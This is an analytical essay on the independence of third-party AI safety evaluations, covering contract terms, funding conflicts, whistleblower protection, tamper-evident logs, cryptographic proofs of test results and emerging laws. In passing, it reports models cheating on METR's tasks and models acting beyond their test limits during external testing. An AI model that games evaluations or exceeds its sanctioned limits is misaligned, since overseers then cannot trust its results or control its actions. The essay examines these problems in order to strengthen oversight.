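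Limiting a visiting researcher to an approved list of employees may be a sensible way to protect unrelated secrets. But the company also learns who wants to talk, and an employee who doubts a result has the most reason to avoid being noticed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the research teams. A company with that power doesn't need to ask a strict evaluator to change anything, because it can refuse to admit them.

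### Who has the last word on the text

The terms are still better than those OpenAI used a year earlier. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from OpenAI's contracts with outside testers. One requires the tester to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything, and counts the tester's own results on an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information. The contract's terms are also confidential, so a tester who objected to OpenAI cutting a result could not have published that result or, without permission, shown readers the clause that allowed the cut. OpenAI said that it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and that it never made payment depend on the results.

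The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group for evaluators, has published minimum conditions for embedded assessments. According to Charnock and colleagues' summary, evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and avoid significant commercial ties to the developer and pay that depends on the outcome. An evaluator that sets these conditions on its own risks losing the work to a more accommodating competitor, so it helps if all evaluators set the same ones.

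Several evaluators have also adopted a standard called AEF-1, a list of questions about the conditions under which they worked. It can reveal poor conditions but cannot prevent them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) gives the example of SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with a new model before release, but SecureBio got four. AEF-1's guidance is that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio cut the scope of its tests and disclosed all of this, so readers know that its assessment was rushed.

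OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators report which claim they tested, the exact system, the tools and computing budget the model had, and how they checked for distortions such as cheating. It also recommends reporting which apparent successes they disqualified and why. In its example, METR first estimated GPT-5.4's 50% time horizon at about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers removed the successes that came from cheating. Publishing both figures keeps the original estimate visible alongside the corrected one, as a recorded override does.

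The playbook is good on how to explain a changed result, but it does not cover who decides what the report says or who keeps the original data. It also includes a request that evaluators run at least one test of OpenAI's models with Codex, the company's own tools for programming agents. OpenAI reasonably wants a test that reflects how people use the models, and evaluators can add other tests. However, the LSE GV314 Group's study of British research found that sponsors influence conclusions most when they help to specify the work, and OpenAI is helping to specify the method for evaluating its own models.

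The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, is more cautious about access. It supports outside assessment "where appropriate", to complement but not replace a company's internal safety work, and says evaluators should receive only the information they need. It leaves methods for sharing findings and paying evaluators to future work.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from ISED, the Canadian government's innovation department, recommends that evaluators disclose as much as possible by default and, where feasible, enough for others to repeat the work.

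| Document | What evaluators may see | Who has the last word on the report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract excerpts (2025) | Models, with non-public information where the evaluation needs it | OpenAI, by written approval |
| Frontier Model Forum (2025) | The minimum necessary | Not settled |
| Charnock and colleagues (2026) | What comparable employees see, unless the developer gives a reason | The evaluators, apart from narrow redactions |
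| Apollo's agreement with OpenAI (2026) | Selected models, data and staff | Apollo, apart from confidential material and unconfirmed statements by employees |

The difference between minimum access and access by default matters most when evaluators find something unexpected. If they must show that they need a document, they have to know that it exists, and they won't ask for the first draft of a finding unless they have some reason to think it differed from the final version.

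### Pay, access and secrets

Evaluators who take no money from developers, such as METR, still depend on them for access and can have personal ties to them. METR has disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI companies' staff, and that some of its people have close personal relationships with employees of those companies. The field is small, so a rule against such ties would exclude many of the people who can do the work.

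Donations make it easier for METR to turn down a bad contract, though it still can't evaluate an unreleased model without the developer's consent. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in all of 2024.

Anthropic is instead paying for an embedded team itself. The team, from the consulting firm Accenture's AI specialists, Faculty, will have employee-like access. Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies, so a damaging report could cost Accenture much more than the evaluation fee. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had settled how to fund independent evaluators and said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

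Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that evaluators can depend on developers through more than direct fees. An evaluator who used to work for a developer may still own shares in it, and one who hopes to work there next has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people who move between developers and evaluators, and standard contract terms so that a company cannot look around for the most lenient evaluator. They also want a body modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to check the evaluators.

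The best evidence for pooled funding is still the trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat, and nobody has run a comparable test with AI evaluators. Such a test would be harder to run because there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations, and fewer have the skills for any given test, so a lottery would have few to choose from.

Developers have reason to be careful about which outside evaluators they give access to. An evaluator could take a valuable training method to a competitor, and someone who stole an evaluator's password could use a dangerous model. Outside testing can also go wrong by accident. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two of its external testing partners had found cases of models acting beyond the limits of their tests.

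These concerns partly support embedded assessments. Evaluators who work on the developer's premises do not need to connect over the internet, and the developer can give them company laptops and record what they open. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator bound by a strict waiting period before joining a competitor could be less of a risk than an ordinary employee, who may be free to join one immediately. Some senior American bank examiners must similarly wait a year before taking a job at a bank they supervised.

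Security concerns justify close control of devices and a check of the report for secrets, but they rarely justify a veto over its conclusions. For example, Anthropic could let METR publish its overall conclusions in November because they revealed little about the company's methods.

When developers control evaluators' devices, changes to the record are harder to detect. In the monitoring pilot at OpenAI, the evaluators' laptops never left the building. Charnock and colleagues accept bans on taking copies away and rules about deleting notes. An evaluator who later suspected that somebody had changed the evidence would, like an Ofsted inspector, have nothing of their own to compare it with. Charnock and colleagues list escrow, in which a third party holds the evaluators' notes, as a safeguard for the developer, but it would help evaluators here too. Letting evaluators take home a daily hash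 of their notes and drafts would be cheaper.

### Names and dissent

A developer usually publishes its test results in a *system card*, a report released with a new model under the company's name. Individual engineers don't sign it, so an engineer who thinks a published result is wrong cannot object by withholding a signature, and readers cannot tell who reached the result or whether anyone disagreed.

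Outside evaluators are easier to identify because their organisations publish under their own names and some researchers also speak for themselves. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked on the report on the Hugging Face break-in, wrote publicly after its release that the AI agents' analysis had often been wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Without his statement, readers would have had less reason to doubt that analysis. He could speak freely partly because he did not work for the developer.

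None of the standards described above would require an individual evaluator to sign a finding. Charnock and colleagues would usefully make a senior employee of the developer answer for the company's response, but in accounting this would be like naming the client's finance director and not the auditor. Having the lead evaluator of each internal test sign the finding, in a file that outside evaluators could read, would go further, because the outside evaluators could then ask that person directly whether the published result was the one they reached.

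Staff who disagree have little protection. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. According to *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it had dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said the company had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

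OpenAI said that the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it had not dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the researchers called this explanation a pretext. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz quotes the Wall Street Journal's account, in which OpenAI also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. OpenAI did not say publicly what else had happened.

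The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss someone who leaks its secrets, and an employee whose job is to brief evaluators can easily say more than the rules allow. But if Korbak's account of the meeting is correct, OpenAI made the dispute much harder to resolve by giving him no written reason. The effect on other staff is the same whoever is right. Balesni relayed colleagues' accounts of being afraid to speak and worrying that the company would search their personal phones. Embedded evaluators rely on people like them to say which documents to ask for.

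California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, protects employees who assess or manage the gravest risks when they report a serious danger to their superiors or to state or federal authorities. It may not protect those who report a changed result to METR, because an outside evaluator is neither a superior nor a government authority.

Evaluators need protection from retaliation. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 2)* (2024) describes a 2024 workshop where the AI auditor Deb Raji listed the lack of such protection among the main obstacles in her field. Speakers there called for *safe harbours*, which are promises not to sue or punish researchers who test a system in good faith. Charnock and colleagues propose writing one into each contract. They also want evaluators to be able to report serious wrongdoing to the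 authorities without retaliation from the developer or their own employer. Protection from employers matters because an evaluation company that hopes for another contract has a reason to silence staff who report wrongdoing.

### Logs that outsiders can check

An AI test can leave a more complete record than a school inspection. A *run log* is a file that records which version of a model was tested, what instructions and tools it had, what it did, and how the scorer marked it. If the evaluator digitally signs each log, adds it to a hash chain and gives the latest hash to an outsider, nobody can alter a log unnoticed. The storage and signatures cost very little compared with running the model.

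It is harder to prove that no logs are missing. If each test has a 50% chance of putting a model above a threshold, a developer that runs the test five times has a 97% chance of getting at least one result below it. The developer can then publish the log of that run, with a valid signature, and delete the others. To prevent this, the evaluator has to number and record each run before it starts. An auditor could also compare the logs with the developer's records of computer use, which would show runs that have no log.

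Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, quotes researchers who found that AI agents' records are often partial and "seldom protected against silent modification". He proposes scoring the record of each decision an agent made by whether it contains enough to reconstruct the decision, including what the agent did, what it had permission to do, what the monitoring system could see and which policy applied.

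Solozobov applied a simplified twelve-item version to existing logs. Four sets of logs that looked alike scored between 0.458 and 0.833 (5.5 to 10 of the 12 items). None contained enough information to replay a decision under different conditions, such as with a different permission. He also built an artificial example in which a rule for releasing a model blocked a bare log that scored 0.542 and accepted a fuller version that scored 0.667.

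The idea is useful because two tests with the same result can leave behind very different evidence. But the trial was small. It ran no new models and used only logs from one real testing tool, the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, and some in generic formats. The score measures only whether the record is complete enough, so a complete and carefully forged log would score well.

### Proving that a test took place

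Two stronger methods would let outsiders confirm a result without seeing the model or trusting the developer's files. One uses secure hardware, where part of a chip runs a program in memory that even the computer's owner cannot read. The chip first computes a hash of everything it loads, including the model and the test. After the test, it signs a statement that this model produced this score on this test. The chip stores the signing key internally, and its manufacturer certifies the key. If a manager at the developer changed the score afterwards, the new score would not match the signed statement.

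This method also works when the developer and the evaluator don't trust each other, because the developer does not have to hand over its model and the evaluator does not have to reveal the test questions, which the developer could otherwise train the model to answer. However, everybody must trust the chip's manufacturer and design, and security researchers have repeatedly found ways to break the security of such chips.

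The other method uses a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a calculation was correct without revealing the secret numbers used in it. The developer publishes a hash of its model. After the test, it publishes the answers and a proof that the model with that hash produced them. Anyone can check the proof quickly without having to trust a chip. But creating the proof takes far more computing than running the model, so the method is a poor fit for the largest models. It also suits tests made of fixed questions better than tests in which an agent works for hours with outside websites and tools, because the proof covers only the calculation.

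| Method | What it proves | Cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed, chained run logs | Nobody has changed the log since the evaluator lodged its hash | Low | False entries and runs that nobody logged |
| Solozobov's score | The log holds enough detail to reconstruct a decision | Low once the tools exist | Whether the details are true |
| Secure hardware | A particular model got a particular score on a particular test | Special equipment and set-up | Flaws in the chip, weak tests, unpublished runs |
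| Zero-knowledge proof | The same, without trust in a chip | Very high for large models | Weak tests, unpublished runs |

Controls against changing results don't stop a weak test from making a dangerous model look safe. OpenAI's playbook cites the UK AI Security Institute's tests of hacking ability, in which a tenfold increase in the model's computing budget improved its performance by up to 59%. The model was still improving at the largest budget. A developer could run the same test on a small budget and publish valid proof that the lower score was never changed.

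Neither method stops a developer from choosing which results to publish. Meta could have produced a valid proof for every private version it tested on Chatbot Arena and still published only the best result. A proof also covers only the model whose hash it contains, so readers need a separate guarantee that the company released that model.

Brundage and colleagues rank audits by four levels of assurance. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that the best current practice reached the lowest level and that the top two were not yet technically or organisationally feasible. They recommended that the leading developers aim for the second-lowest level in the near term.

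### What the law requires

Laws on AI evaluation are new and mostly concern whether a company tests its models and publishes its plans. The table covers the main laws. The wording of the European and Illinois rules comes from Charnock and colleagues.

| Rule | Status | Duty | Effect on the original result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, Appendix 3.5 | Voluntary code that developers choose to sign | Have qualified, independent outside evaluators test models | Another organisation also has results |
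| California SB 53 | Law | Publish and justify a changed safety framework within 30 days, and send the state summaries of certain risk assessments | The state holds a dated summary |
| Illinois SB 315 | State legislation from 2026 | Hire a third party each year to audit compliance | The auditor can ask for records |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the US Congress | License private organisations to check AI companies | None yet |

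Appendix 3.5 of the European code comes closest to a rule separating evaluators from developers. It covers models only in defined situations, and signing the code is optional. Outside evaluators who run their own tests have results that the developer cannot edit, but their contract with the developer determines whether the public sees those results.

California's duty to justify a changed framework bears on the unannounced changes that Zhu counted in *Silent Revision*, but it leaves individual results alone.

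Another part of SB 53 may do more to protect a rating, although it has a different purpose. Developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The developer can't secretly change the summary once the state has it. This resembles giving an outsider a hash of the result, except that the state can read the summary. However, the developer writes the summary, and a finding could be softened before the state receives it.

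Illinois goes furthest on auditing. SB 315 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which must describe how they use third parties, and to have an independent auditor check each year that they comply with these duties. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its own framework without testing its models, which is consistent with NPR's report in September 2026 that no law yet required outside evaluation of models. If a framework promised to keep every evaluator's first finding, the Illinois auditor could check that the company had done so, but a company could avoid this check by leaving the promise out.

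California added two laws in September 2026, with support from Anthropic and OpenAI. One sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, private bodies that would check whether AI companies meet safety criteria, and the other creates a state register of AI auditors. CNBC reports that the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would use similar organisations nationally. Congress has not passed the bill. The policy nonprofit Fathom proposed a model in which the government would license these organisations. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that without government oversight they could come to depend on the big developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff".

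The main federal arrangement is a one-page accord that the leading companies signed at the White House in September. President Trump called it "morally binding". The companies agreed to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Each company chooses its own evaluator and negotiates its own terms.

None of these duties requires anyone to keep the evaluator's first finding. A lawmaker could create such a duty by copying, almost word for word, the American auditing rule on contrary evidence or the clinical-trial guideline on audit trails, but would then have to decide who inspects the records.
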